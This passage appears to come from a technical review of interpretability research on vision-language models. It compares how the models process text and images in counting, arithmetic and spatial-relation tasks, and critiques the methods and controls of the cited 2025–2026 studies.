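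A successful exchange of components between the two circuits is much better evidence of shared function than overlap would be, but it has a weakness. Overlap counts every component equally, although a few may account for most of a circuit's effect. The circuits share about a fifth of their query components. If these include the most important ones, the exchange could succeed because of them, even if the remaining components are not equivalent. Exchanging only the components that the circuits do not share would test this.

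The swap changes which components stay intact, but it doesn't move any activations from a picture to a text. In a text run, the components selected on pictures still process text. The result shows that these components are good enough for the text task, but not that they compute the same intermediate quantity in both cases or represent it in the same way.

### Does the loss of position explain the data result?

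The words in a list do not line up with image patches, so when the researchers exchanged the data parts, they ignored positions and kept each borrowed component intact at every data position. For example, a head that was important only at the third word of the list stayed intact at every image patch. The exchange may therefore have failed because it discarded positions rather than because the two data parts do different things.

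Ignoring positions should not remove anything useful, though, because a head kept intact at every patch is also intact at the patch where it matters. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compared circuits with and without positions on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The circuits with positions were about as faithful with orders of magnitude fewer edges. This suggests that most of the copies of edges at other positions are unnecessary, but not that they are harmful. Extra parts can still lower a circuit's score, as the added connections did for DoubleIO.

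A simple control would show whether losing position information could explain the failure across modalities. A researcher could remove the position information from the data part of a text circuit, then put that part back into the same circuit. If faithfulness stayed near 80%, the lost positions could not explain the failure. Nikankin and colleagues report no such control, so the size of the effect is unknown.

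A similar experiment with speech gives another reason to want one. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that accept both text and audio, using written sentences and synthetic speech. It also found that the query and generation parts could be exchanged but the data parts could not. In one model, Qwen2-Audio, the data parts had an overlap of only about 0.01. In the other, Ultravox, the overlap exceeded 0.40, yet faithfulness still fell almost to the random level.

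The exchange did not work better in Ultravox, even though speech has no two-dimensional layout and the overlap there was substantial. Perhaps the same heads and neurons do different things with sounds and words. This way of exchanging data parts may also fail even when the parts are equivalent, since Cho and colleagues again matched whole stretches of data without matching exact positions. The near-zero overlap for images makes different processing likely there, but I would not treat the data result for images as settled until someone has run the control.

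### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues then compared the activations directly. For each visual token, they found the token in the matching text prompt with the most similar activation at the same layer, and they averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose gradually through the layers. By the time the visual tokens most resembled text, the later token positions had already received most of the image information they use.

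This suggested a way to improve the models without further training. In *back-patching*, the researcher runs the model on a picture and stores the visual tokens' activations at a late layer. The researcher then runs the model on the same picture again, replacing the visual tokens' activations at an earlier layer with the stored ones. The question's words can then use information from visual tokens that already resemble text.

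With the best choice of layers, back-patching raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average, or about 32% of the gap between images and text by the researchers' estimate. Gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. The average over the other 14 combinations of model and task, leaving out Pixtral on sentiment, was about 3.7 points. Back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. Repeating the back-patch usually made the models worse.

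Searching over many pairs of layers and reporting the best one tends to exaggerate the gain, unless the final score comes from prompts not used in the search. Back-patching might also help because it gives the visual tokens extra processing, whether or not they come to resemble text. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than those for images in roughly 79% of cases.

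That control favours their explanation, but many of the text tasks left little room for improvement. Qwen already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic correctly, so no intervention could have added more than 0.8 points, while images left room for 32.4. Cho and colleagues explain a similar result differently. When speech and text contradicted each other, back-patching the audio raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. They attribute this to a stronger audio signal, which competes better with the text. Late activations might help with pictures for the same reason. Back-patching is therefore useful evidence that early visual tokens limit accuracy, but weaker evidence that they do so because they don't resemble text.

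### A model that counts to 49 in pictures

To control what the model learned, Pang and colleagues trained a small VLM from scratch, with two layers in its image encoder and two in its language decoder. They first trained it to count up to 99 occurrences of a given letter in strings of 361 characters. They then trained it to count up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards, while continuing to train it on text. The number of white stones varied, so the model could not rely on how full the board was.

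The model had learned to write every number up to 99, but had never seen a picture that called for a number above 49. If it had a single concept of number for both kinds of input, it might have been able to count 75 stones using what it had learned from text, but it could not. Accuracy on pictures was 100% up to 49 stones and fell to 0% at 50. Accuracy on text was 100% up to 99 and dropped sharply at 100, so the model had not learned a general rule for counting in text either.

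The encoder gave the model enough information to count the stones. Pang and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to detect whether each visual token represented a black stone. Adding up the probe's answers gave the correct total for boards with as many as 120 stones, although it was trained on boards with no more than 49. The masking experiment described earlier suggests that the model uses this information, though masking five stones lowered its count by exactly five only about three-quarters of the time. Because the probe detects individual stones and the researchers added them up, the result shows that information about each stone is available to the model but does not show that the model represents a total such as 75.

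A comparison task gives better evidence about number. The model saw a Go board and a string of characters and had to answer "True" if the number of stones matched the number of target letters. Training for this task again used boards with at most 49 stones. Accuracy was above 70% over much of the range from 50 to 99 stones, but fell to chance (50%) from 100 onwards. The paper's introduction mentions a successful comparison at 110, which its results do not support. The model could have done this task with only an approximate sense of quantity if the unequal pairs differed by a wide margin.

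Pang and colleagues take this to mean that the model retains a sense of magnitude and fails only when it has to name the number. Their *fractured magnitude hypothesis* is that the model represents visual and textual quantities separately, with no link between them for numbers it has not seen in pictures. But to match 75 stones with 75 letters more often than chance in the comparison task, the model must put the two quantities into a comparable form, which is hard to reconcile with completely separate representations.

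The wrong answers clustered at 49, at small numbers such as 5 and 6, and at no answer. The small numbers suggest a simpler problem, which is that the model might get the first digit right and then stop. It writes each digit as a separate token, so "5" could be the correct first digit for a board with 57 stones. In its training on pictures, a first digit of 5 always ended the answer because no board had 50 or more stones. Sorting the wrong answers by the true number of stones would show whether the model is stopping early.

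### What the 73.58% figure measures

The main evidence that the small model uses separate mechanisms comes from its attention heads. Pang and colleagues removed heads one at a time to find the smallest set that preserved the model's answer, then compared the sets for counting in pictures and in text. They report that the two sets do not overlap in 73.58% of cases.

This is the share of 6,400 test examples in which the two sets had no head in common. It does not mean that 73.58% of the heads are specific to one kind of input. The difference matters because the decoder is so small. With two layers and two heads per layer, it has only four heads. If each task needed one head and the heads were chosen at random, the sets would be disjoint in three-quarters of examples:

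| Heads needed for pictures | Heads needed for text | Chance that random sets share no head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 17% |

So 73.58% could be at chance level or far above it, depending on how many heads the sets usually contain. Pang and colleagues give no random baseline. Nikankin and colleagues use a normalised overlap to deal with this problem.

Separate heads would not explain the collapse at 50, even if the two versions do use them. The search for a minimal set requires a correct answer to preserve, so it presumably applies to counts that the model gets right in both versions. Separate heads evidently do not stop the model from counting perfectly in that range.

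### The check on a larger model

Pang and colleagues repeated part of the study on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open VLM released in 2025, using six-by-six boards with up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy on pictures dropped once there were more than five stones and approached zero by 15, while its accuracy on text stayed above 50%. Probes on the encoder's output still recovered the number of stones with an average error below 0.1, and probes remained more than 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the decoder.

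The errors also differed. On text, the model was often off by exactly one, as if it were following a procedure with a small fault. Its answers on pictures were widely scattered, which looks more like estimation.

This shows that a large model can also have the information it needs and still give the wrong count. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NumerosityVLM*, similarly found that the number of objects is readable early in the image encoder and that differences in performance between models are mostly associated with the language model. But the check does not reproduce the main experiment. Qwen3-VL was almost certainly trained on pictures of 6 to 20 objects, so numbers missing from its training cannot explain its failure in the same way. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that the true count and the count a model outputs correspond to different directions in its activations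 even for 1 to 9 objects. Pang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison task or the analysis of heads on Qwen3-VL, so the only evidence that it uses separate mechanisms for pictures and text is its pattern of errors.

### The same numbers in different coordinates

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for a common number space in *Beyond the Readout*. They gave Gemma4-12B additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, as text or as printed images, and analysed only the calculations that the model got right in both forms.

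They looked at the residual stream at the last position before the answer, in layer 43 of 48. For each form and operation, they trained a method to find 22 directions that control the answer. If one prompt's answer is 52 and another's is 71, replacing the first prompt's values along these directions with the second's should make the model write 71. This worked in 69% to 86% of cases.

The researchers then used the directions found on text to change answers to images, and vice versa. A score of 0 means the directions worked only as well as random ones, and 1 means they worked as well as directions found on the type of input being tested. For the same operation, the average score was 0.532. The text and image directions are therefore related but not identical.

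The score rose to 0.914 when the researchers fitted a rotation and a single change of scale to translate between text and images, then tested this translation on calculations they had not used to fit it. A random rotation did not work. The fitted translation turns and resizes the whole set of directions together, so it preserves the relations between numbers and cannot correct each number separately. Such a simple translation could distinguish a different encoding from a different mechanism. Unlike the swap test, it applies a change measured on text to the processing of an image.

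The text and image versions might still look alike only because the model is about to write the same digit in both. To check, Juan and colleagues separated the 22 directions into 9 that strongly affect the next digit and 13 that have no direct effect on it. They then replaced the model's values along the 13 directions with those for a different number, for example 57 when the model was about to write 52. The model still wrote 5 first, but its top choice for the second digit changed to match the new number in 77.6% of cases. The model had evidently worked out more than the next digit. The relations between numbers along these 13 directions were also similar for text and images. The main results held in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

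This is evidence against the idea that VLMs in general lack a common number space, but it does not refute Pang and colleagues on counting. Reading "17 + 35" from an image mostly requires recognising printed digits, after which the calculation is the same as in text. To count stones, the model must work out the number from separate objects. The study also tested only numbers the model could handle in both forms.

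### Why the two studies disagree

Counting was one of the five tasks that Nikankin and colleagues studied, and the query and generation parts of its circuits were as interchangeable as those of the other tasks, so counting is not the main reason.

Training range explains much of the difference in behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues asked about seven objects, well within the range of numbers their models had seen in pictures. Pang and colleagues' most striking result concerns numbers that their small model had never had to give for a picture. Components can be interchangeable on familiar inputs without enabling the model to handle new ones. The collapse at 50 shows that learning to write "75" for text did not transfer to pictures, and the results of Nikankin and colleagues do not contradict that.

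The two studies interpret their results differently mostly because they used different methods. Both found that, for familiar numbers, text and pictures rely on partly or mostly separate components. Pang and colleagues inferred separate mechanisms from this, while Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components between text and pictures and found that many were equivalent. Swapping is more convincing on this point, because separate components can implement either the same mechanism or different ones.

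Running the swap test on the small model, for boards with up to 49 stones, would make the two studies much easier to compare. For larger numbers, a researcher could take the activation at the last position when the model counts 75 letters and insert the part that carries the number into a run on a board with 75 stones. If the model then answered "75", it could turn that representation into an answer after a picture as well as after text, and the missing step would be forming the representation from the stones.

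### What a text circuit can predict about pictures

A text circuit is a reasonable guide to what a VLM does with the question and the answer if the model performs well on both versions and the inputs are familiar. In the cube example, a researcher who knew how the model uses "left of" to select an object in the text version would have a good hypothesis to test on the picture. The researcher would still need to run separate patching experiments, because the swap test supports using the text circuit as a guide only for whole parts of a circuit.

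The text circuit is a poor guide to which components perform the task on images, especially at the question. Disabling the heads found on text may not remove a behaviour for images, because other heads can produce it there, so this has to be checked separately. Interventions on activation directions found on text also need a translation before they are applied to images. When Juan and colleagues applied such directions without one, the average score over same-operation and different-operation pairs was only 0.334. Fitting the translation requires examples of both versions, so even a shared mechanism cannot be transferred from text studies alone.

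A text circuit is almost no help in predicting how the model gets from patches to objects, because the text version gives the model the objects directly. The two circuits have the least in common in their data parts. The step from patches to objects is also the part of the task that changes most when photographs replace drawn scenes.

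## Spatial relations: do mechanisms found in drawn scenes hold in photographs?

Spatial questions are a good test of how far findings from drawn scenes carry over to photographs, because a researcher can ask where one object is relative to another in either kind of image. Three studies from 2026 make this comparison, and a fourth examines a small model trained on images only ten pixels wide. The evidence suggests VLMs relate two named objects in much the same way in drawn scenes and photographs, but some use a different mechanism when asked where a single object is in the picture.

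### Two pathways from the picture to the answer

A VLM produces its answer at the generation position, and information from the picture can get there in two ways. In the *direct pathway*, attention heads at the generation position read the visual tokens themselves. In the *text-mediated pathway*, the words of the question first take in information from the visual tokens, and heads at the generation position then read it from the words. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tested which pathway Qwen3-VL-4B uses on three tasks, each with drawn and natural images:

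- **Recognition.** "What is the shape of the object in the image?" for drawn scenes, and questions like "What is the person holding?" for photographs.
- **Relations.** Where is one object in relation to another?
- **Localisation.** Where is an object in the image as a whole?

The drawn scenes show coloured shapes on a white background, with 400 scenes for each task. Recognition and localisation scenes contain one shape, placed above, below, left or right of the centre, and relation scenes add a second shape in the centre. The natural images come from existing datasets, with 146 for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localisation.

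To tell the pathways apart, the researchers gave the model conflicting information. If a photograph showed a dog to the left of a cat, they first ran the model on the mirror image, where the dog is on the right, and stored the activations at the question's words in every layer. They then ran the model on the original photograph, replacing the activations at those words with the stored ones. The visual tokens now indicated "left" and the words indicated "right", so the answer showed which the model relied on. For drawn scenes, they changed or moved a shape instead of mirroring the image, and for natural recognition, they paired photographs of different objects.

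| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the words | Answer follows the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawn | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Drawn | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | Natural | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Drawn | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Localisation | Natural | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

Recognition is direct and relations are text-mediated in both kinds of image, while localisation changes from one pathway to the other.

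The researchers also patched one layer at a time to see at which layers the information moves. They measured the effect with a *restoration score*, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 like the patching effect in the IOI example, but uses the probability of the second image's answer instead of a logit difference. For relations, patching the visual tokens restores the second answer in the early layers but stops working after the middle ones, where patching the words restores it instead. For recognition, patching the words has no effect at any layer. For localisation, patching the words has no effect in drawn scenes, but in natural images it raises the score to nearly 1 in the middle layers.

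About two-fifths of the natural relation pairs come from What'sUp, a set of staged scenes that contain only two objects and are not much more cluttered than the drawn ones. But the same sequence of layers appeared in all five relation datasets, including ordinary photographs from COCO and Visual Genome, so the simplicity of the What'sUp scenes probably doesn't explain why the pathway held. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B also used the same pathways as the 4B model, as did InternVL3.5-4B, which is from another model family.

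### The task that changed pathway

The study suggests that localisation changes because natural scenes contain distractors, so the model may first have to find the object named in the question. The drawn task doesn't require this. If a picture contains only a circle, "Where is the circle in the image?" has the same answer as "Where is the shape?", so the model can ignore the word "circle". The change may have more to do with the number of objects than with the use of photographs. Drawn scenes with several shapes would distinguish the two explanations, but the drawn localisation scenes had only one shape each.

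The 100% accuracy on the drawn localisation task also depended on considering only the words "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". Without this restriction, the model's first choice was "center" in 184 of the 400 scenes and never "top" or "bottom". But this does not explain the change of pathway, since the model followed the image in all 200 drawn pairs, whichever positions they involved.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, used the text-mediated pathway for localisation in both kinds of image, so the change does not occur in every VLM. LLaVA is less useful for checking the result on relations because it answered only 28.5% of the drawn relation questions correctly, compared with 24.8% when given no image, which leaves few meaningful pairs to patch.

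Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated pathway, although accuracy stayed about the same. Paraphrasing the prompt without changing the task or answer format did not change the main pathway for any task. Adding answer options to make a model's output easier to score may therefore change the mechanism under study.

### A pathway can be idle and still sufficient

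The researchers repeated the patching with random pixels in place of the second image, inserting the words' activations from the original picture into that run. They also blocked attention, first from the generation position to the image, which closes the direct pathway, and then from the question's words to the image, which closes the first half of the text-mediated pathway.

| Task and images | Accuracy from the words, with a noise image | Direct pathway blocked (points) | Words cut off from image (points) |
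|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, natural | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, natural | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation, drawn | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, natural | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For drawn recognition, the words determined none of the answers in the first experiment but were enough for all of them in this one. These results are compatible because the words contain the shape's identity in both cases, and the model answers from the visual tokens when they show a different shape but from the words when the visual tokens show only noise. The text-mediated pathway is then a backup, rather like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, except that here accuracy hardly drops.

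On drawn localisation with a noise image, accuracy was 100% but the restoration score was only 0.08. The correct word always ranked above the other three permitted answers, but "center" was the model's most likely answer in 399 of the 400 scenes, which left little probability for the correct word. A logit difference between "left" and "right" would have avoided the problem, because it does not depend on the probability of "center".

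Localisation from the words alone works almost perfectly in both drawn and natural images, so the noise test by itself would have missed the one change between them. Only the conflicting pairs show that the model normally uses the words for one kind of image and the visual tokens for the other.

Relations are text-mediated in both kinds of image, but blocking attention between the words and the image lowers performance by 10.5 points in drawn scenes and 34.9 in natural ones. The conflicting pairs do not reveal this difference. In drawn scenes the model can usually get the answer another way, so a researcher who worked only with them would identify the right pathway but underestimate how much the model relies on it in natural images.

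In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the methods give conflicting results. Patching suggests that recognition is direct, but cutting the words off from the image reduced the model's accuracy on drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image. The direct pathway was still open, so it is evidently not sufficient for this model.

### Where the order of the objects comes from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a VLM's information about left and right, which the route alone does not reveal. *Spatial variable binding* means connecting an object with its properties and with its position relative to other objects. Their drawn scenes contain three squares, three shapes or three pictures of objects in a row or column, and a typical prompt is "The color of the square to the left of the green square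 is". The task resembles the colour-by-position task of Nikankin and colleagues.

They first patched the generation position in Qwen2-VL-7B. Suppose the first image has a red square on the left and a blue square on the right, and the question asks about the left one. For the second image, the question asks about the right square, which is black. Patching from the second run into the first had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20 to 22, the answer became "blue", the colour of the right square in the first image. From layer 23 it became "black". The model therefore selects a position before it retrieves the colour.

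To trace this position signal, Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens that the image encoder outputs. The probes learned to classify each object as left, middle or right from its own tokens. When the researchers applied the probes to the background, the predictions formed vertical strips. The probes also classified the empty areas above and below the left-hand square as "left".

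To test whether the model uses these strips, they took a second image with the outer two squares swapped, then copied its right-hand strip into the left of the first image and its left-hand strip into the right. Every colour stayed where it was, but the tokens now carried position signals from the opposite side. The model's answer switched to the square on the other side. Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer, so the signal must lie partly in the background, and patching only the object would have missed it.

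The second mechanism appears when the encoder's signal is missing. Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and replaced the background tokens with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for squares, 62% for shapes and 43% for objects, where guessing would give 33%. Exchanging the squares' own tokens now switched the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The language decoder can evidently construct some information about order by itself and attach it to the objects.

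The two sources also represent position differently. Cui and colleagues shifted the whole row of squares to one side and found that the encoder's signal combines absolute position in the image with order among the objects, whereas the decoder's signal mostly represents order. Absolute position and order can't be distinguished in scenes with three fixed positions, because the leftmost object is always in the left part of the image, whereas in a photograph both objects may be in the left half.

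The balance between the mechanisms varies by model even in drawn scenes. In Pixtral-12B, exchanging strips changed the answer only in decoder layers 8 to 17, the same layers where the decoder's own signal appeared after the encoder's was removed. Pixtral's encoder seems to contribute little, which might explain why the model answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

### From squares to photographs

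Cui and colleagues followed these findings into more realistic images, but the tests became weaker along the way.

| Images | Accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B | Test of the encoder's signal | Test of the decoder's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, shapes and objects | 100% | Exchanging strips | Exchanging objects after removing the encoder's signal |
| What'sUp composites (1,074 images) | 73% | Exchanging strips, left and right only | None |
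| COCO-spatial (2,687 images) | 96% of 279 two-option items | Amplification, mostly in other models | None |

The composites join two What'sUp photographs that share a reference object, such as a chair, so that it has another object on each side. Swapping strips still changed the answer, both in these composites and for drawn objects on 15 realistic backgrounds. This is good evidence that the encoder's signal does not depend on a blank background. There is no such evidence for the second mechanism, because the researchers could not remove the encoder's signal from natural images precisely enough.

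For COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with labelled spatial relations, they used amplification instead of patching. They added the probe's directions to every visual token:

new token = old token + α × probe direction

The aim was to strengthen the position signal and correct wrong answers. With the best α between 1 and 15 chosen separately for each item, the intervention corrected 54.5% of the errors in Qwen2-VL-2B and 40.2% in Gemma-3-4b, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions.

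These figures overstate the effect because choosing α required knowing which value worked. When Cui and colleagues chose α on some errors and tested it on others, the probe directions corrected 18 of 52 errors for Qwen, compared with 9 for random directions, and 15 of 62 for Gemma, compared with 7. Amplification can also make correct answers wrong. With α fixed at 6, accuracy over all 440 items rose from 60.0% to 70.9% for Qwen but only from 52.7% to 53.6% for Gemma.

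Transfer between datasets is more impressive. In Qwen2-VL-2B, directions learned from What'sUp composites corrected 46.9% of held-out left/right errors on COCO, compared with 6.2% for random directions. The directions the probe finds in staged scenes therefore also affect the model's answers about ordinary photographs.

It is less clear that amplification works by strengthening the signal. The formula as written makes the same addition to every visual token, so it adds no information about which object is on the left. It may make later layers rely more on position information that is already there. If so, amplification would support the mechanism less strongly than exchanging strips does.

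The questions changed along with the images. In the drawn scenes the model had to name a colour, a shape or an object, whereas for COCO it had to answer questions like "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* classifies the first kind as recognition, which is direct, and the second as relations, which are text-mediated. This difference would explain why exchanging strips in the drawn scenes still worked as late as layer 24, long after visual tokens stop mattering for relation questions in the other study. It also means that the COCO questions do not test the same computation on harder pictures.

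### Location codes on the words

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, studied relation questions on photographs from the start. In their *mirror-swapping* experiment, they ran a model on a COCO-spatial photograph and on its mirror image, then copied some activations at one layer from the second run into the first. Copying the activations for all the visual tokens reversed the answer in early layers, and copying those for all the words reversed it in later layers. Copying only the activations for the words that name the two objects reversed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

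This supports the text-mediated account of relations and also indicates that the model stores the dog's location mainly at the word "dog". The control, which recoloured the photographs instead of mirroring them, provides little evidence because recolouring barely affects whether the answer is "left" or "right". The control's score therefore divides by a number close to zero and ranges from about −20 to 20.

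They next tried to isolate the location information as a vector, which they call a *spatial ID*. They placed 3D models of objects at each position of a four-by-four grid, over random natural backgrounds, and recorded the activation at the object's name:

spatial ID at a position = activation with the object there − average activation over all positions

Suppose that, along one direction, the activation at "cup" is 2, 4 or 6 when the cup is on the left, in the middle or on the right, and the activation at "shoe" is 11, 13 or 15 for the same positions. Subtracting each object's average, 4 for the cup and 13 for the shoe, leaves −2, 0 and 2 for both, so the result depends on location and no longer on the object. Kang and colleagues averaged the vectors left by this subtraction over many objects, and in the middle layers the averages formed an approximate grid.

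Adding the resulting vectors to activations for real photographs changed the answers in the expected direction. On 100 COCO images, moving an object's code towards the right made the answer "right" more likely, whichever answer had been correct. The same codes also affected answers about whether objects were near or far apart, and whether one was between two others. Across 11 models, codes chosen to oppose the original answer reversed it in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

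This is direct evidence that codes from artificial scenes work in photographs, but the intervention was strong. The vectors were five times as long as the activation they modified, which probably explains why even random ones reversed so many answers. The researchers also reported results from the three layers where the spatial IDs worked best and used those same layers for the random vectors, which favours the spatial IDs.

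The codes also help explain failures in photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 11B version of LLaMA-3.2, wrong answers on COCO-spatial tended to occur when the codes at the object words disagreed with the objects' true positions. The later layers used these codes as usual, so a mechanism found in drawn scenes can still operate in a photograph but give the wrong answer because the codes it receives are wrong. Blurring parts of the images suggested that LLaVA's errors often began with its encoder failing to detect the right object, whereas LLaMA's arose later.

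Training on artificial scenes also improved accuracy on photographs, a further sign that the two kinds of image share something. When Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2-2B on their artificial scenes, its accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 85% with ordinary training, and to 91% when the training also rewarded correct spatial IDs.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, codes that differed only in height also changed the answers to questions about "in front" and "behind". In many photographs, things farther away appear higher up, so the model may have learned to treat height as a sign of distance. Flat drawn scenes have no depth, so they could not have revealed this. Cui and colleagues used amplification to correct 14 of 20 held-out errors about front and behind in Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 6 using random directions, but they do not explain how the model represents depth.

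### A model of ten pixels

The most controlled of the four studies, *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026), uses no photographs. It concerns CLIP-style models, which have separate encoders for images and text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Many VLMs use an image encoder of this kind. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa trained a miniature version on images made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object fills one pixel, and a number stands for its kind. The captions have the form "17 is on the left of 19".

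The model could match captions to pairs of objects it had only seen individually, provided it was trained on enough kinds of object. Adding more kinds helped much more than adding more arrangements of the same kinds. The model can memorise a few pairs, but with many pairs it does better to learn a rule about position.

The researchers then simplified the model to one layer with four heads so they could write out how its attention works. A class token collects information about the whole image. Its attention to each pixel depends on the content and position of both the token and the pixel, and multiplying these out gives four terms. The important one combines the content of the class token with the position of the pixel. In one head, this term rises steadily from left to right, so the head tends to attend to whichever object is farther right, while other heads favour the left.

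Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the position term adds 0.2 per pixel, and that the identity term adds 0.6 for object 17 and 1.0 for object 19. If 17 is at pixel 8 and 19 is at pixel 3, their scores are 2.2 and 1.6. If they swap places, 17 scores 1.2 and 19 scores 2.6. The object on the right scores higher both times. But if 17 is at pixel 4 and 19 is at pixel 3, the scores are 1.4 and 1.6, and the head attends to the object on the left because its identity adds more. Yamamoto and colleagues found both kinds of case in the trained model.

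Removing the term reduced accuracy to nearly 50%. The model could still identify the two objects but not their order. The slope was missing in models that failed to generalise, and it appeared again when the researchers used four-by-four-pixel images.

This study explains how an encoder can turn each token's position into information about the order of objects, a question the larger studies leave open. The explanation may apply to some VLMs better than others. Cui and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4b's encoder, which adds a learned position vector to every patch, has strips before its first attention layer. Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder introduces position only within attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers. The term that Yamamoto and colleagues removed does not exist in the same form in Qwen2-VL-7B's encoder, though they argue mathematically that encoders of this type could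 produce a similar slope by other means.

Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether large VLMs use such slopes on photographs. Their images also give the model each object as a single labelled token, so the model never has to group patches into objects. The result is best treated as a hypothesis about encoders, which a researcher could test by looking for heads with a left or right slope and removing that slope while the model processes photographs.

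### Where drawn scenes were a good guide

For relations between two named objects, mechanisms found in drawn scenes have generally held in photographs. The text-mediated pathway appears in both kinds of image, and location codes from artificial scenes change answers about photographs. Two other findings from drawn scenes also held, that recognition is direct and that the encoder spreads position information into the background, although the evidence for this spreading in unstaged photographs is indirect.

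The drawn scenes were a poor guide to localisation, to depth, and to how much a model depends on the text-mediated pathway. In each case the drawn task left out something the photographs required. The scenes had no depth, and the localisation scenes had no second object to confuse with the first. Photographic detail seems to have mattered less than these omissions, since realistic backgrounds alone did not remove the strips.

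One hypothesis that would explain most of the pathway results is that a word in the question carries visual information mainly about the thing it names. Relation questions name both objects, so their locations can attach to those words. "What is the person holding?" does not name the object it asks for, so the model has to read the answer from the visual tokens. When the possible answers are listed, that object is named, and recognition relies more on the words. Localisation in drawn scenes is the exception, because the question names the shape but the model can find a lone shape without using its name.

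If this hypothesis is right, adding a second shape to the drawn localisation scenes should make Qwen3-VL use the text-mediated pathway there too. Researchers could then correct the drawn task without giving up control over the scenes. If localisation stayed direct with several shapes, something else about photographs would have to explain the change in pathway.

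## Counting and colour: do they stand for wider visual reasoning?

Findings from counting and colour tasks matter more widely only if models use the same mechanisms to answer harder visual questions. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, argue that this is true of counting. They report that many of the attention heads VLMs use to count also matter for spatial and mathematical questions. They also found that training a model on simple counting pictures slightly improved its general visual abilities, while training on colours and shapes did not.

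Whether this supports their claim depends on whether the shared heads do the counting or only carry and output an answer computed elsewhere in the model.

### Dots, polygons and generated photographs

Che and colleagues made three sets of images, each with 1 to 10 objects. SynDot has black dots 8 pixels wide on a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, each in its own grid cell so that none overlap. SynPoly has coloured polygons with three to six sides. SynReal has 180 photorealistic pictures of animals, cars or people, which came from an image generator and were checked by hand by the researchers. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right number.

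| Model | Dots | Polygons | Realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.12% | 53.74% | 73.48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.22% | 70.34% | 88.79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.07% | 33.30% | 54.27% |

They conclude that the models count better in realistic images than in simpler ones, and attribute this to their training images. But Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better on dots. With only 180 realistic images, a score near 73% could easily be off by 6 points in either direction, so its results show no clear difference between the two sets.

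Object size may partly explain why the other two models do better on realistic images. *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of drawn shapes in images 280 pixels wide. When the shapes were well spaced, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 55% for 14-pixel shapes to 76% for 56-pixel shapes. The dots in SynDot are smaller than any of these shapes.

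Most of Qwen2.5-VL's errors in counting dots were small, and its answer was within one of the true number for 96% of the pictures. Che and colleagues compare this to human vision, which is exact for a few objects and approximate for more. In a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, pictures with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots overlapped.

### How the count reaches the answer

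To trace the count through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che and colleagues used 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. At each layer, they patched one group of tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer changed to the other picture's number.

Replacing the visual tokens reliably changed the answer in the early layers. From layer 15 of 28, their influence fell sharply, while the last prompt token's influence rose to a peak at layer 23. The count therefore moves from the visual tokens to the last token in roughly layers 15 to 22. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same shift. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not, but it is a poor test because it counts badly.

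Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect, so counting uses the direct pathway, as recognition does, rather than the text-mediated pathway used for spatial relations. The pictures contain only dots, so the model can count them without using the word that names them. The result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis that a word carries information about the object it names. Adding squares to the pictures would show whether the pathway changes when the question has to specify which shapes to count.

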